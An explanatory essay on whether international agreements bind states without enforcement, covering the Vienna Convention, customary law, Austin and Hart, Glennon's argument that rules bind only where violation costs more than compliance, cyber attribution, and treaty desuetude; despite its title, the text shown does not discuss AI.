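# Can international agreements bind states without reliable enforcement? The cost-of-violation argument and agreements on powerful AI

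## What does it mean for a treaty to bind a state that no one can force?

International law is the set of rules that states accept as law in their dealings with one another, on matters ranging from air travel and telephone traffic to the use of armed force. Inside a country, a legislature makes the law, courts apply it even to people who never agreed to it, and the police can compel anyone who refuses. Among states, there is no world legislature, no court that can summon every government, and no police force to enforce judgments. States still conclude many treaties and call them binding, and lawyers and political scientists have long disagreed about what "binding" can mean under these conditions. Some hold that a treaty rule binds a state only where breaking it would leave the state worse off than keeping it. Others think that a state can have a real obligation even when it could break the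 rule without losing anything, or that states keep rules for reasons that have little to do with penalties.

### How states make treaties and custom

Most of the rules about treaties are in a treaty, the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). Article 2 defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever the parties call it. Oral agreements fall outside the Convention but can still have legal force. Anthony Aust (2006) gives a rare modern example in *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969)*. In a 1992 telephone call, the prime ministers of Denmark and Finland settled a lawsuit about a Danish bridge, and Finland dropped the case in return for a payment.

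Negotiators first adopt a treaty's text, which at an international conference takes a two-thirds vote unless the participants choose another rule. Adoption does not commit any state to the treaty's obligations. Each state must consent for itself, and a state that stays out owes nothing under the treaty. Signature is enough to show consent if the treaty provides for that, but many treaties also require ratification, a later formal act by which the state confirms that it accepts the obligations. A state that has signed but not yet ratified must not defeat the object and purpose of the treaty, unless it makes clear that it will not join. The treaty enters into force when its own terms for doing so are met or, if it has no such terms, when every negotiating state has consented. The Vienna Convention, for example, was adopted on 22 May 1969 and required 35 ratifications, which took more than ten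 years to collect, so it entered into force only on 27 January 1980.

It may owe the same thing under customary law, however. This law is unwritten, and states make it by what they do. The UN General Assembly resolution *Identification of customary international law* (2018), which annexes conclusions by the UN's International Law Commission, sets two tests. There must be a general practice, meaning one that is widespread, representative and consistent. States must also accept the practice as law (*opinio juris*), meaning that they follow it from a sense of legal right or obligation. Rolling out red carpets for visiting presidents is a widespread practice, but it is not law, because governments do it out of habit. A practice need not have lasted any particular length of time to become law. Silence can be evidence of acceptance if states were in a position to react and the circumstances called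 for a reaction. A state that objects clearly and persistently while a rule is forming is not bound by the rule for as long as it keeps objecting.

Treaty and custom often overlap, and the overlap is extensive for the Vienna Convention. In 1999 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, interpreted an 1890 treaty between Britain and Germany in a dispute between Botswana and Namibia. The Court applied the Convention's rules of interpretation, although neither Botswana nor Namibia was a party to the Convention and it does not cover treaties made before it took effect. Aust expects the Court to treat virtually all of the Convention's substantive rules as custom, so he thinks it matters little that only 105 of some 191 states had joined by 2006.

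The central rule is *pacta sunt servanda*, Latin for "agreements must be kept". Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes every treaty in force "binding upon the parties to it" and requires them to perform it in good faith, but it sets no penalty for a breach. A state cannot use its domestic law to justify breaking a treaty, and it may withdraw only as the treaty or the Convention allows. If a treaty has no exit clause but implies a right to leave, the state must give at least twelve months' notice. Whether a rule can also lapse because states ignore it, a doctrine called desuetude, is disputed.

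### What a wronged state can do

Penalties of a kind do exist, and the injured state can impose most of them. Its main tool is the countermeasure, in which it suspends one of its own obligations to the wrongdoer until the wrongdoer complies again. For instance, it might suspend landing rights for the other state's airlines. The rules on countermeasures are in the articles on state responsibility, which the UN General Assembly annexed to a resolution in 2001. The Assembly only took note of the articles and commended them to governments, though Tams (2002) regards the resolution as a milestone in the development of international law.

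The articles set conditions on countermeasures. The injured state must first call on the other to stop, give notice and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights. Its response must be proportionate to the injury, may not involve force or affect fundamental human rights, and must end once the wrongdoer complies. A larger limit, outside the text, is the injured state's leverage. A small country that withholds cooperation from a large one may mostly hurt itself. Some breaches also injure no other state in particular. If a government tortures its own citizens in violation of a human rights treaty, the other parties may demand that it stop, but the articles leave open whether they may take countermeasures.

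Article 60 of the Vienna Convention provides a second remedy, for a *material breach*. A material breach is either a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not allow or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. If the treaty has two parties, the victim may suspend or end it. If it has more, the others may suspend or end it if they all agree, and a party that the breach specially affects may suspend it towards the wrongdoer. Any party may also suspend its own performance if the breach radically changes everyone's position. Disarmament is the standard example of this last case, since one state's secret rearmament takes away the others' reason to stay disarmed. The state invoking the breach must notify the other parties and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months for objections.

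Suspending a treaty after another state breaches it frees the injured state from its own obligations but does not give it what it was promised. A state that joined a pollution treaty to get cleaner air does not get it by polluting in return. Article 60 also rules out suspending provisions that protect people in humanitarian treaties, so a government may not mistreat prisoners just because its enemy does.

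The UN Security Council comes closest to an authority that can force states to comply. Under the United Nations Charter, all members agree to carry out its decisions, and it can order them to cut trade, transport, communications and diplomatic relations with a state, or authorise military action. But it must first find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, so it cannot use these powers just because a state has broken a customs agreement. Its decision then needs nine votes out of fifteen, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block it by voting against. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on proposals for a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or force, so a permanent member can veto measures against itself. The Council also depends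 on states' consent for troops, which the Charter expects states to supply under special agreements that each must ratify.

Courts depend on consent too. According to the International Court of Justice's *Declarations recognizing the jurisdiction of the Court as compulsory* (2022), a state may accept the Court's jurisdiction in advance, but only towards other states that have accepted the same obligation. The Court's Statute also lets states make their acceptance conditional on reciprocity or limit it to a fixed period (see Tomuschat 2019). States can also withdraw it. The United Nations' list of declarations marks the acceptances of Bolivia, Brazil, Colombia and El Salvador as expired or ended. In July 2024, Poland withdrew its 1996 acceptance and made a new declaration, according to the Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. If the losing state ignores a judgment, the winning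 state can turn to the Security Council, where the veto again applies.

Whichever route the wronged state takes, then, the pressure ultimately comes from other states, and some of them must be willing to apply it. The American international lawyer Michael Glennon (2003), in *Sometimes a Great Notion*, calls these costs "horizontal" because other members of the system impose them, whereas a domestic offender faces an authority above him. He includes the slow, indirect cost of a damaged reputation.

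### Three senses of "bind"

Someone who says that a treaty binds France may be making any of three claims. The first is that the treaty is legally valid for France, meaning that France consented to it, it is in force, and nothing in the law of treaties has ended it. The second is that the treaty has practical force, meaning that France acts differently because of it. The third is that France has a moral obligation to keep the treaty, much as a person is obliged to keep a promise. Much of the dispute over whether international law is "really" binding arises because some people assert one of these claims while others deny a different one.

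Glennon gives an example of a rule that is legally valid but has neither practical nor moral force. If a city council orders residents to brush their teeth every day, the ordinance is valid as long as the council acted within its powers. But it has no practical force over residents who already brushed their teeth and would have continued anyway, and someone who goes to bed without brushing has hardly committed a moral wrong. A rule can also have practical force without being valid. For example, a government may observe a treaty that it has signed but never ratified, because its neighbours have threatened to retaliate if it does not.

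### Austin's doubt and Hart's reply

In *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832), the English jurist John Austin defined a law, in the strict sense, as a command that a sovereign backs with a sanction, some harm that is likely to follow disobedience. A sovereign is a person or body that most of a society habitually obeys and that habitually obeys no one else. Independent states have no common superior to command them, so by this definition the rules between them, including treaties, are not law. Austin classed these rules as "positive morality", together with the rules of honour and fashion. He denied only their legal validity, and he allowed that nations keep them partly for fear of provoking general hostility.

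In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the Oxford philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that a threat is neither sufficient nor necessary for an obligation. If a gunman orders you to hand over your money and you do, you were *obliged* to hand it over, but no one would say that you had an *obligation* to. And a man whom the army has called up has an obligation to report for service even if he is certain that he will never be caught. That would be a contradiction if "obligation" just meant "likely punishment". On Hart's account, an obligation requires a rule that people treat as a common standard, pressing one another to conform and taking a breach as grounds for criticism. States behave this way about treaties. They protest against breaches by citing the rule, and the accused government usually replies with a legal defence.

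This seems right as far as it goes. The fact that no one will punish a breach does not show that there was no obligation. But the argument does not make international law the equal of domestic law, and Hart did not claim that it did. He compared international law to the law of a simple society, which has rules of conduct but no legislature, no courts with compulsory jurisdiction and no agreed master test for telling which rules are valid.

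Glennon raises Austin's doubt with a different argument. He argues that all rules of international law rest on the consent of states, including *pacta sunt servanda*, the rule that treaties bind. But consent that a state cannot withdraw is not really consent, so a state may reject that rule, which leaves the other rules without a basis. He draws on Hersch Lauterpacht, a judge of the International Court, who reasoned in a 1957 case that a state has undertaken no obligation if it alone decides whether it has one. If *pacta sunt servanda* rests on something other than consent, Glennon says, the resulting duty is moral and not legal.

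Hart had already answered a version of this argument. A promise creates an obligation only where there is already a rule that promises bind, and that rule cannot get its own force from a promise. So consent cannot be the source of every obligation. International law does not seem to rest on consent alone either, since a newly independent state is bound by the general rules, including the one about treaties, without having agreed to them. The General Assembly's text on custom fits Hart's account better than Glennon's, because it exempts a state that objects while a rule is forming but not one that changes its mind later. Glennon's premise looks like the weak point in his argument. But he has a further worry that Hart's account does not remove. On that account, a rule exists only if states really treat it as a standard, and governments can make legal arguments without accepting the rules they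 cite. Glennon points out that a state that rejects a rule entirely may still plead an exception to it merely to avoid retaliation.

### Keeping a rule and being changed by it

The American law professor Louis Henkin remarked that almost all nations observe almost all of their international obligations almost all of the time. Even if he was right, it would not follow that the obligations have practical force. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* (Meyer 2014) distinguishes compliance from effectiveness. *Compliance* means that a state's conduct matches the rule, while *effectiveness* means that the rule caused the conduct, so the state would have behaved differently without it.

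Russia's record under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement that limited greenhouse gas emissions from industrial countries, shows that a state can comply with a limit that has no effect on its own emissions. The Protocol measured each country's emissions against their 1990 level. The Soviet economy collapsed after that, shutting down so much industry that Russia had already made huge reductions by the time it ratified. It could stay within its limit by doing nothing. Meyer adds that the United States tried to arrange a similar outcome in advance. In the negotiations over acid rain, it argued for a standard based on the best available technology, much of which it had already installed at home. Because states write the rules they will have to keep, a high rate of compliance may only show that the rules were easy to keep.

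A rule can also change what a state does even when the state breaks it. If a government promises to halve its emissions but cuts them by only a third, it has broken the rule, but the rule has still worked if the government would have cut nothing without the promise. Meyer suspects that much of international law is like this, perhaps including human rights treaties, and that counting violations makes it look weaker than it is.

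Effectiveness is the harder of the two to establish, because it requires a comparison with a world in which the rule was never made. For example, governments rarely assassinate one another's leaders. The law forbids it, but Glennon observes that many governments may also fear assassination in return, and their restraint looks the same from outside either way. The same uncertainty affects customary law, because a practice counts towards a customary rule only if states follow it because they believe the law requires it.

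## What is the argument that a rule binds only where breaking it costs more than keeping it?

Glennon (2013) put the argument most briefly in *The Dark Future of International Cybersecurity Regulation*, an article about cyber weapons, where he wrote that law works, in the end, by "making the costs of non-compliance exceed the costs of compliance". Ten years earlier, he had applied the same test to the UN Charter's ban on force in *The UN Security Council in a Unipolar World* (2003, reprinted in TU Dresden's course reader *Konstitutionalisierung der Staatengemeinschaft*). He argued that if states had really meant the ban to bind them, they would have made breaking it cost more than keeping it.

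The 2013 sentence describes when law works, while the 2003 argument is about what states meant to create. In a system that rests on consent, the 2003 argument comes close to a claim about whether there is a law at all. Most of the difficulty lies in getting from the first claim to the second.

### From consent to cost

Put together from several of Glennon's works, the argument runs roughly as follows:

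1. A rule binds a state only if the state consents to it.
2. The consent has to continue. Once the state withdraws it, the rule no longer binds.
3. What a state does is better evidence of its consent than what it says.
4. What a state does depends on costs. It keeps a rule if breaking it would cost more, and otherwise breaks it.
5. So a rule that costs less to break than to keep does not have the consent of states, and does not bind them.

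Hart objects to the idea that all obligation comes from consent, because a promise binds only where there is a rule about promises. Even if Glennon is right that consent is the source of all obligation, he still has to show that consent must continue. In *Remarks by Michael J. Glennon*, given to the American Society of International Law, Glennon (2004) argued that all international rules, in treaties as well as custom, change as states' consent changes. His reason was that the same rule often appears in both, and lawyers have no method for separating conduct that bears on the treaty from conduct that bears on the custom.

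Most international lawyers hold that no state may leave a customary rule on its own, a view set out in *Withdrawing from Customary International Law* (2010). Bradley and Gulati, in *Withdrawing from International Custom*, find this puzzling, because many treaties let a state leave on its own and it is not obvious why unwritten rules should be harder to leave than written ones. Their doubt only partly supports Glennon's argument. A state that leaves a treaty usually gives notice, so the other parties can adjust, but Glennon's argument requires that consent can lapse without notice, through the conduct of a state that still calls itself a party.

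This is why Glennon gives conduct so much weight. He borrows Wittgenstein's remark that to learn whether a man is religious, you should watch him rather than ask him. He adds that governments rarely announce that they reject a rule, because they avoid needless confrontation. If lawyers waited for an announcement, the world would still have the rules of fifty or a hundred years ago.

That is a fair point about what governments say, but it does not tell us how to interpret what they do. Someone who cheats on his taxes may be very keen for everyone else to pay, and a state that secretly breaks a fishing quota may want the quota to survive, since it gains most if the others keep to it. The International Court of Justice took the opposite view to Glennon's in its 1986 judgment on American support for rebels in Nicaragua. It said a customary rule can exist without perfect compliance, as long as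 states generally follow it and generally treat departures as breaches rather than signs of a new rule. In the Court's view, a state that defends its conduct by claiming an exception confirms the rule. Glennon thinks it more sensible to conclude that a state which breaks a rule disagrees with it. Neither inference seems safe in general, because the same breach might come from a government that rejects the rule, one that wants it for everybody else, or one that accepts it but gave in to a large temptation.

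In a later article, *Utopian Quibbling* (2018), Glennon gives another reason for counting violations. He argues that evidence that a rule works is speculative, because nobody knows what states would have done without it, whereas a violation proves that the rule failed to produce the conduct it required. But a violation proves this only for the case in which it occurs. A burglary, for example, proves that the law failed to stop that burglar, but we cannot infer from the number of burglaries how many people the law deterred.

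The link between conduct and cost comes from rational choice theory, which explains behaviour by assuming that people or states compare the costs and benefits of their options. Glennon set out this part of his view in "How International Rules Die" (2005). According to its abstract, reproduced in Anderson's *Michael Glennon's "How International Rules Die"* (2005), he finds the two usual explanations of international obligation, natural law and legal positivism, unconvincing. He prefers the rational choice model because it gives states practical reasons to treat rules as obligatory and measures obligation by how often states break the rule, which can be observed. He thinks rules are one influence on what states do, but not the only one.

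Glennon has objected to being read as an enemy of international law. In a published exchange of letters with Thomas Franck, an international lawyer who had criticised him, he protested that he had used the model "to show why valid rules of international law are obligatory", not to suggest that they are not. Franck answered that only legitimate institutions may declare that a rule is no longer in force, not a state trying to escape it.

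### What Hobbes and Henkin had already said

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes compared sovereigns to gladiators who keep their weapons pointed at one another, because no power stands above them. He thought that without such a power, an agreement that relies on one side to perform later is void as soon as the other reasonably suspects it will not. But he also argued against the "fool" who breaks his agreements whenever he would gain by it. Nobody can survive alone without a common power, Hobbes replied, and others would accept a man known for breaking his word as an ally only by mistake. Michael Doyle and Geoffrey Carlson, whom Glennon quotes, conclude from Hobbes that law among states is weak but relevant. In their reading, states keep the rules that serve their interests, and even when breaking a rule would serve them better, they hesitate to gain a reputation for faithlessness.

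Henkin came closer to Glennon's formula in *How Nations Behave* (1968), where he wrote that nations will keep their obligations "unless violation promises an important balance of advantage over cost". He treated compliance as the normal case, and the word "important" allows for a state passing up a small gain from cheating.

Both men were mainly explaining what states do. Hobbes did say that some agreements become void when one party fears the other will not perform, but he did not think a party was released by discovering that it would gain from cheating. Glennon turns the comparison of costs into a test of whether a rule is law. He also explains when states can make violation costly, and how a rule lapses if they do not.

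### The condition as an inequality

Take a single decision and leave aside what may follow from it in later dealings. Let *C* be the cost of compliance, which includes the gain the state could have had by breaking the rule. Let *L* be the total penalty, counting retaliation, sanctions and lost reputation together, and let *p* be the probability that other states detect the breach and respond. The state keeps the rule if

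*p* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose a state would gain 10 (*C*) by breaking a rule, and the penalty is 15 (*L*). If the probability of detection and response is 0.5, the expected penalty is 7.5, which is less than the gain, so the state breaks the rule. At 0.8 the expected penalty is 12, and the state complies. The break-even probability is *C* divided by *L*, here two thirds. Better detection cannot secure compliance if the penalty is smaller than the gain. With a penalty of 9, the state would break the rule even if it were certain to be caught and penalized.

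Henkin's version would give a different result when breaking the rule is only slightly better than keeping it. At a probability of 0.5, the state's net gain from breaking the rule is 2.5, so Glennon's inequality predicts a breach. But a government that breaks its word only for an important advantage might forgo a gain that small.

The probability *p* also depends on several steps. Other states have to notice the violation, find out who committed it, and then act. If they succeed at each step nine times in ten, *p* is about 0.73 and the expected penalty is 10.9, just enough to deter. If they succeed eight times in ten, *p* falls to about 0.51, the expected penalty drops to 7.7, and the state cheats.

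A response can also take away the violator's gain. Koplow (2016), writing about a treaty to abolish nuclear weapons, argues that violations would have to be detected and answered quickly enough to deny the violator any military benefit, as a last resort by destroying the illegal weapons. In the example above, suppose others still have only an even chance of catching a state that cheats, but undo its gain whenever they do. The state's expected gain is then 5, less than its expected penalty of 7.5, so it complies. Koplow worries that the response might not come, because the Security Council would ordinarily have to authorise a strike and the violator might be a permanent member or an ally of one.

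Each government estimates all these quantities for itself. A penalty that would stop an ordinary government will hardly deter a ruler who expects to lose everything if he loses office. Glennon gives the examples of Muammar Gaddafi, who ignored every legal obligation while trying to keep power in Libya, and Bashar al-Assad in Syria, whom the prospect of prosecution did not seem to deter.

The inequality tests whether a state will comply, so a state can satisfy it even when the rule has no practical force. A state with nothing to gain from a breach satisfies it without any penalty, as Russia did under its Kyoto limit. The penalty changes what a state does only if the state would gain from breaking the rule and the expected penalty is greater than that gain.

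### When violation is expensive

Glennon lists conditions that are normally present when legal cooperation works. The parties are roughly equal, expect to deal with one another again, trust one another, and agree on basic values. They lose a lot by refusing to cooperate, and what is good for each is also good for the group. Social norms support the legal norms, and cheaters and free-riders are easy to spot and punish.

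Most of these factors affect either the cost of breaking a rule or the cost of keeping it. Future dealings raise the cost of breaking it because the injured party can withhold cooperation. Trust matters because a state that gives up a weapon while its rival secretly keeps one is left at a disadvantage, so it will count the risk of being cheated as part of the cost of compliance.

Two states with roughly equal forces can both accept a limit on those forces because it does not lock either into an inferior position. Equality also gives each a reason to want the law's protection. The 2003 article takes this idea from James Madison, one of the framers of the American constitution, who argued that the strong submit to law because they cannot be sure of staying strong. A state that feels certain of its power lacks that reason. Glennon notes that Britain opposed legal limits on naval blockades when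 it had the strongest navy, while the young United States, which was weak, supported them.

He illustrates the lack of shared values with the response to a 1999 speech in which UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan said that the world should not allow massive violations of human rights to stand. About half of the member states commented. Roughly a third of these accepted armed intervention for humanitarian purposes in some circumstances, a third opposed it in all circumstances, and the rest took no clear position. Governments that disagree about whether an act is wrong are unlikely to join in punishing it.

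Glennon gives supporting social norms more weight than their place in the list suggests. According to the abstract of the 2005 article, law cannot operate effectively without underlying norms that are not themselves legal. Glennon also allows that law comes closer to being an independent cause of what states do in transport, communication and trade than where national survival is in question. The inequality suggests that this is because a government gives up little by honouring another country's landing rights, but may believe that it gives up everything by honouring a limit on the weapons it relies on.

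It is less clear how strictly he means the list. He says only that the conditions "normally exist", and one missing condition can hardly stop a rule from binding, since very unequal states keep trade agreements with each other every day. It seems best to read the conditions as factors that raise the cost of violation or lower the cost of compliance, so that more of one can make up for less of another. On his account, however, the other conditions cannot make up for being unable to identify the violator.

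### Why attribution comes first

Attribution means establishing which state is responsible for an act. Glennon says attribution, more than anything else, "makes law work". In the inequality, it is one of the factors multiplied to give *p*. If nobody can tell who committed the breach, *p* is close to zero, so the size of the penalty makes no difference.

An attacker who is identified can face retaliation, legal action and disgrace. During the Second World War, President Roosevelt publicly promised "full and swift retaliations in kind" if the Axis powers used poison gas. Glennon finds it entirely plausible that this threat restrained Hitler, although carrying it out would itself have been illegal. Legal action against a state can bring sanctions and reparations, as it did for Iraq after it invaded Kuwait. Prosecutors could indict Radovan Karadžić and Ratko Mladić for war crimes in Bosnia only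 because they knew who the two men were. Because outsiders could trace the chain of command, the public condemned several American officials for the mistreatment of prisoners, even though no court punished them.

Cyber weapons threaten this kind of deterrence because the attacker is hard to identify. To attribute an attack to a state, investigators have to trace it to a computer, then to the person using it, and then to the government or organisation that person worked for. Glennon wrote in 2013 that sophisticated government attacks are normally very hard to trace at any of these levels. Suppose victims notice every attack and punish every attacker they identify, but identify only one in ten. The penalty of 15 that worked earlier would then amount to an expected penalty of 1.5, and deterring an attack worth 10 to the attacker would take a penalty of more than 100.

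Secrecy also makes it harder to agree on rules. States hide their cyber capabilities, so none of them can tell whether a proposed limit would leave it ahead or behind, and Glennon does not expect them to settle core security questions by guesswork. He argues that no verifiable treaty can control the secret writing or storage of code for an attack. Secrecy hinders customary rules too, because these grow out of a visible record of what states do, and governments have been unwilling to discuss the incidents they were involved in.

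But Glennon did not think attackers could count on staying hidden. His counterexample is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. Anti-virus companies discovered it, a specialist in Hamburg connected it with the failing centrifuges, and in 2012 *The New York Times* reported that the United States and Israel were behind it. Officials leak because they want credit for their successes and want adversaries to fear them. Glennon thought some regulation was possible because attackers know someone may expose them. But he expected it to be shallow, since each government would want rules that permitted its own operations and restricted those of its rivals.

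Glennon argues that the longer it takes to identify an attacker, the less likely a forceful response becomes, so even a correct attribution may come too late to matter. The United States treated a Libyan-sponsored attack on its soldiers at a Berlin nightclub as an act of war. When Pan Am flight 103 was bombed two years later, investigators took years to confirm that Libya was behind it, and in the meantime the American and British governments handled the bombing as a crime.

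Later scholarship partly fits Glennon's forecast. According to Shahaf, states have developed no specialised legal regime for cyber operations, and lawyers apply the existing law of armed conflict to wartime operations, with several core issues unresolved. *Taming the Lawless Void* (2020) finds that governments read existing rules in ways that discourage attacks on themselves while leaving them free to respond, which is the self-serving pattern Glennon expected. But it also finds that states have firmly rejected the idea that cyberspace is lawless. If a rule were worth nothing where attribution is poor, it is hard to see why governments would take such trouble interpreting it. Perhaps they expect to identify attackers often enough for the rules to matter, or perhaps they want a legal ground for responding when they do.

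### Is a rule that fails to constrain still law?

The obvious objection to Glennon is that he confuses practical force with legal validity. Jaye Ellis, in an article in TU Dresden's reader, uses the name formalism for the view that a rule is law if the proper authority adopted it by the proper procedure, whether or not anyone obeys it. Glennon's inequality may predict when states will keep a treaty, but it doesn't establish whether the treaty is in force.

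In his 2004 remarks, Glennon answered the objection by conceding that failed rules can still influence governments, much as social norms influence individuals. But, he said, "We simply do not call them law because they are not seen as obligatory." This answer is stronger than the objection allows, at least for customary international law. Acceptance as law is part of the legal test for custom, so if states really stop regarding a customary rule as obligatory, the rule fails by the legal system's own standard.

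But this answer also changes the test, from whether states lose more by breaking a rule than by keeping it to whether they see the rule as obligatory. Suppose a government breaks a rule for a large gain, hides what it did, and denies everything when a newspaper finds out. Breaking the rule was worth it, yet the government behaved as though it expected others to hold it to the rule. If its own lawyers had also advised in private that the act was illegal, that would be good evidence that it saw the rule as obligatory. If obligation depends on what states accept, low penalties can help to explain why acceptance fades, but they cannot replace evidence that it has faded. Protests, apologies and legal advice also have to count.

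Dehn (2018), in *When Constitutional Rules May No Longer Be Law*, makes a similar point, drawing on Hart. He agrees with Glennon that law rests on something like consent, but argues that states express consent by recognising a rule as authoritative, judging violations of it and putting pressure on violators, as well as by obeying it. That pressure can range from a demand for compensation to public condemnation or punishment. Suppose one state invades another and a hundred governments condemn it. Glennon would count the invasion against the rule, whereas Dehn would count the condemnations in its favour. Dehn seems right about such a case. He stops short of formalism, though, because he thinks a rule's status as law becomes doubtful if states also stop recognising and enforcing it. He believes the rules on the use of force are now in this position, though states could still revive them.

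In 2018 Glennon cited the Austrian legal theorist Hans Kelsen, who wrote that the validity of law "presupposes a minimum efficacy". This supports the idea that a rule everybody ignores is not law, but gives much less support to the claim that a rule binds only where breaking it costs more than keeping it. If 180 of 190 states keep a rule and the other ten lose little by breaking it, the rule still has far more than the minimum efficacy.

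### Can a rule bind one party and not another?

The costs of breaking and keeping a rule differ from state to state. Suppose two states would each gain 10 by breaking the same treaty, and others would detect and punish either violation with a probability of 0.8. The small state faces a penalty of 15, so its expected cost is 12 and it complies. The large state faces a penalty of only 8, because its trading partners are afraid to punish it harder. Its expected cost is 6.4, so it breaks the treaty. Under this argument, the treaty binds only the small state.

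This is unsurprising as a description of practical force, but as a statement of law it conflicts with the basic rule that a treaty in force binds its parties, strong or weak. Customary law also applies to strong and weak states alike. *Withdrawing from Customary International Law* quotes the International Court of Justice as saying that customary rules must have "equal force for all members of the international community". The law does exempt persistent objectors, states that openly object to a rule while it is forming. Fon and Parisi examine their position in *Stability And Change In International Customary Law*. But a weak state can object as well as a strong one, and the exemption does not cover a powerful state that accepts a rule and later finds it can break it with little consequence.

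Releasing each state as soon as the costs allow is also somewhat circular. Part of the penalty for breaking a treaty comes from other governments regarding the act as a breach. They protest, claim compensation and take countermeasures, which are lawful only as a response to a wrong. If the treaty never bound the large state, it did no wrong, and the others lose their legal ground for imposing the costs that were supposed to decide whether it was bound. Glennon could reply that retaliation works without a legal ground, as Roosevelt's threat over gas may have done. But then the threat restrains the state, and the rule adds little.

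Glennon's own account of how rules stop being law avoids the problem, because it does not decide state by state whether a rule binds. He writes of massive violation by numerous states over a long period, and allows at most that the rules on the use of force may now differ between Europe and Africa or the Middle East. On this account, a single state that loses little by breaking a rule is still a lawbreaker. The rule itself stops binding only when so many states break it, because they lose little by doing so, that the rest stop treating it as law.

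## Can a treaty rule lapse because states ignore it?

Desuetude, the lapse of a law through long disuse, goes back to Roman law. Glennon uses the word for his account of how international rules stop binding. But most international lawyers who accept desuetude require more than he does before they consider a rule lapsed, and they distinguish it from two other ways in which states' conduct can affect a treaty.

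Suppose several states have a treaty that limits fishing in a shared sea. If they all forgot about it, stopped sending the reports it requires and left it off their lists of treaties in force, that would be desuetude. If they kept applying it but all counted only adult fish towards the limit, that would be subsequent practice, and a court would probably read the limit that way. If a general custom developed that gave each coastal state control over the fish near its shores, that would be subsequent custom, and it might displace the treaty. None of these changes happens merely because some parties exceed their quotas.

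### How a treaty falls into disuse

In *La désuétude en droit international public*, the Geneva law professor Robert Kolb (2007) finds two elements in the usual definitions of desuetude. The parties must not have applied the treaty for a long time, either by doing nothing or by acting against it, and they must have accepted this as lawful.

Among the examples lawyers usually cite, Kolb found only one court decision that clearly applies the doctrine and explains why. Austria had restricted land sales to foreigners, fearing that they would buy up its holiday regions. Such restrictions often conflicted with old economic treaties, and in 1973 Austria's Constitutional Court had to decide whether one of these, a 1930 treaty with Germany, still applied. It decided that the treaty had lapsed. Austria had left the treaty off a list of its agreements with Germany that it gave the Western Allies after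 the Second World War, and Austrian local authorities had ignored it. Germany had objected to neither. Germany had also left the treaty off its own regular list of treaties in force, and had not mentioned it when the European Communities were standardising their members' trade agreements with other countries.

None of these facts would have been enough alone. The decisive one seems to be that Germany, whose citizens stood to lose, behaved as if the treaty was over. If Germany had kept protesting, Austria would have been in breach.

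Disuse alone is weak evidence that a rule has lapsed, because some rules are rarely needed. Governments apply the rules on diplomatic immunity every day, but they hardly ever have reason to use the right of angary over aircraft, which lets a country at war requisition foreign planes. Some rights also have an effect when nobody exercises them. A permanent member of the Security Council may get a draft resolution changed just because the others expect it to veto the original.

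Courts have been reluctant to find that a treaty has lapsed. In 1971 France argued before the European Court of Justice that part of the Euratom treaty had lapsed because the European Commission had not used its powers under it, and the Court replied that it would not presume a lapse. In 1987 the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal noted that Iran could easily have ended a treaty with the United States by giving notice, and took its failure to do so as a sign that Iran still considered the treaty in force. Kolb thinks a failure to give notice can also suggest the opposite, since a state that believes a treaty has already ended has no reason to give notice.

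### Tacit agreement or objective rule?

Lawyers disagree about what ends a treaty in a case like the Austrian one. Most say the parties have tacitly agreed to end it. On this view, the years of disuse are only evidence of that agreement, and desuetude is a name for one way of proving it. Others say an objective rule of international law, usually a customary one, ends a treaty once the parties have stopped applying it for long enough and no longer regard it as binding, even if they never agreed to end it.

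The International Law Commission decided that whether an ignored treaty lapses depends on the parties' consent. In 1957 its rapporteur, Gerald Fitzmaurice, wrote that if the parties behaved for a fairly long time as though a treaty did not exist, one could presume that they had agreed to drop it. That presumed agreement would end the treaty, not its age or disuse. The Commission's final report of 1966 took the same position, so it gave desuetude, the lapse of a treaty through disuse, no article of its own. Under what became Article 54 of the Vienna Convention, the parties can end a treaty at any time by consent, including consent shown by their conduct.

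Kolb thinks the disagreement makes almost no difference to a court, which either way has to look at what the parties did and ask what each could reasonably have understood from the other's conduct. But he thinks custom better describes what happens. Governments usually abandon a treaty gradually, with one of them ignoring it and the other saying nothing, and they never actually agree to end it. He regards the tacit agreement as a convenient fiction that protects the belief that only its own will can bind a sovereign state. The Austrian case supports his view, since nobody could say in which year Austria and Germany had reached their supposed agreement.

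The best-known argument over desuetude, the lapse of a rule through disuse, came in the *Nuclear Tests* cases. In 1973, Australia and New Zealand sued France in the International Court of Justice over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the Pacific. To show that the Court had jurisdiction, they relied partly on the General Act of 1928, a League of Nations-era treaty in which states agreed to submit their disputes to judges or arbitrators. France replied that the Act had lapsed. The Court never settled the point, because in 1974 it held that there was nothing left to decide after France announced that it would stop testing in the atmosphere.

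Four judges did address the question in a joint dissent. They reasoned that a treaty with many parties ends only if all of them agree, expressly or tacitly. They found no such agreement and concluded that the Act was still in force. Kolb also thinks the French argument was unfounded, because states had alternated between ignoring the Act and treating it as in force. France itself had referred to the Act in a lawsuit against Norway in the 1950s. In January 1974, while the Pacific cases were still pending, it gave formal notice that it was leaving the Act. Notice would have been unnecessary if the Act had already lapsed, though France may have given it as a precaution. Turkey later made the same argument about the Act in a case that Greece brought, and the Court again avoided the question.

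A treaty with many parties might also lapse between some of them and continue between the rest. Kolb compares an extradition treaty among four states to six separate treaties, one for each pair, so two of the states could let it lapse between themselves. A disarmament treaty cannot be divided this way, because each party's restraint depends on everyone else's.

### Practice that settles what a treaty means

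Conduct can also settle the meaning of a treaty that remains in force. Article 31(3)(b) of the Vienna Convention requires interpreters to take into account any later practice in applying a treaty that establishes the parties' agreement about its meaning. The UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2018), which annexes conclusions by the International Law Commission, explains that the parties must share an understanding of what the treaty means, be aware of it and accept it. Not all of them have to act on it, because silence can count as acceptance, much as it can when a custom forms. If they have merely agreed not to apply the treaty for a while, they have not taken a position on its meaning.

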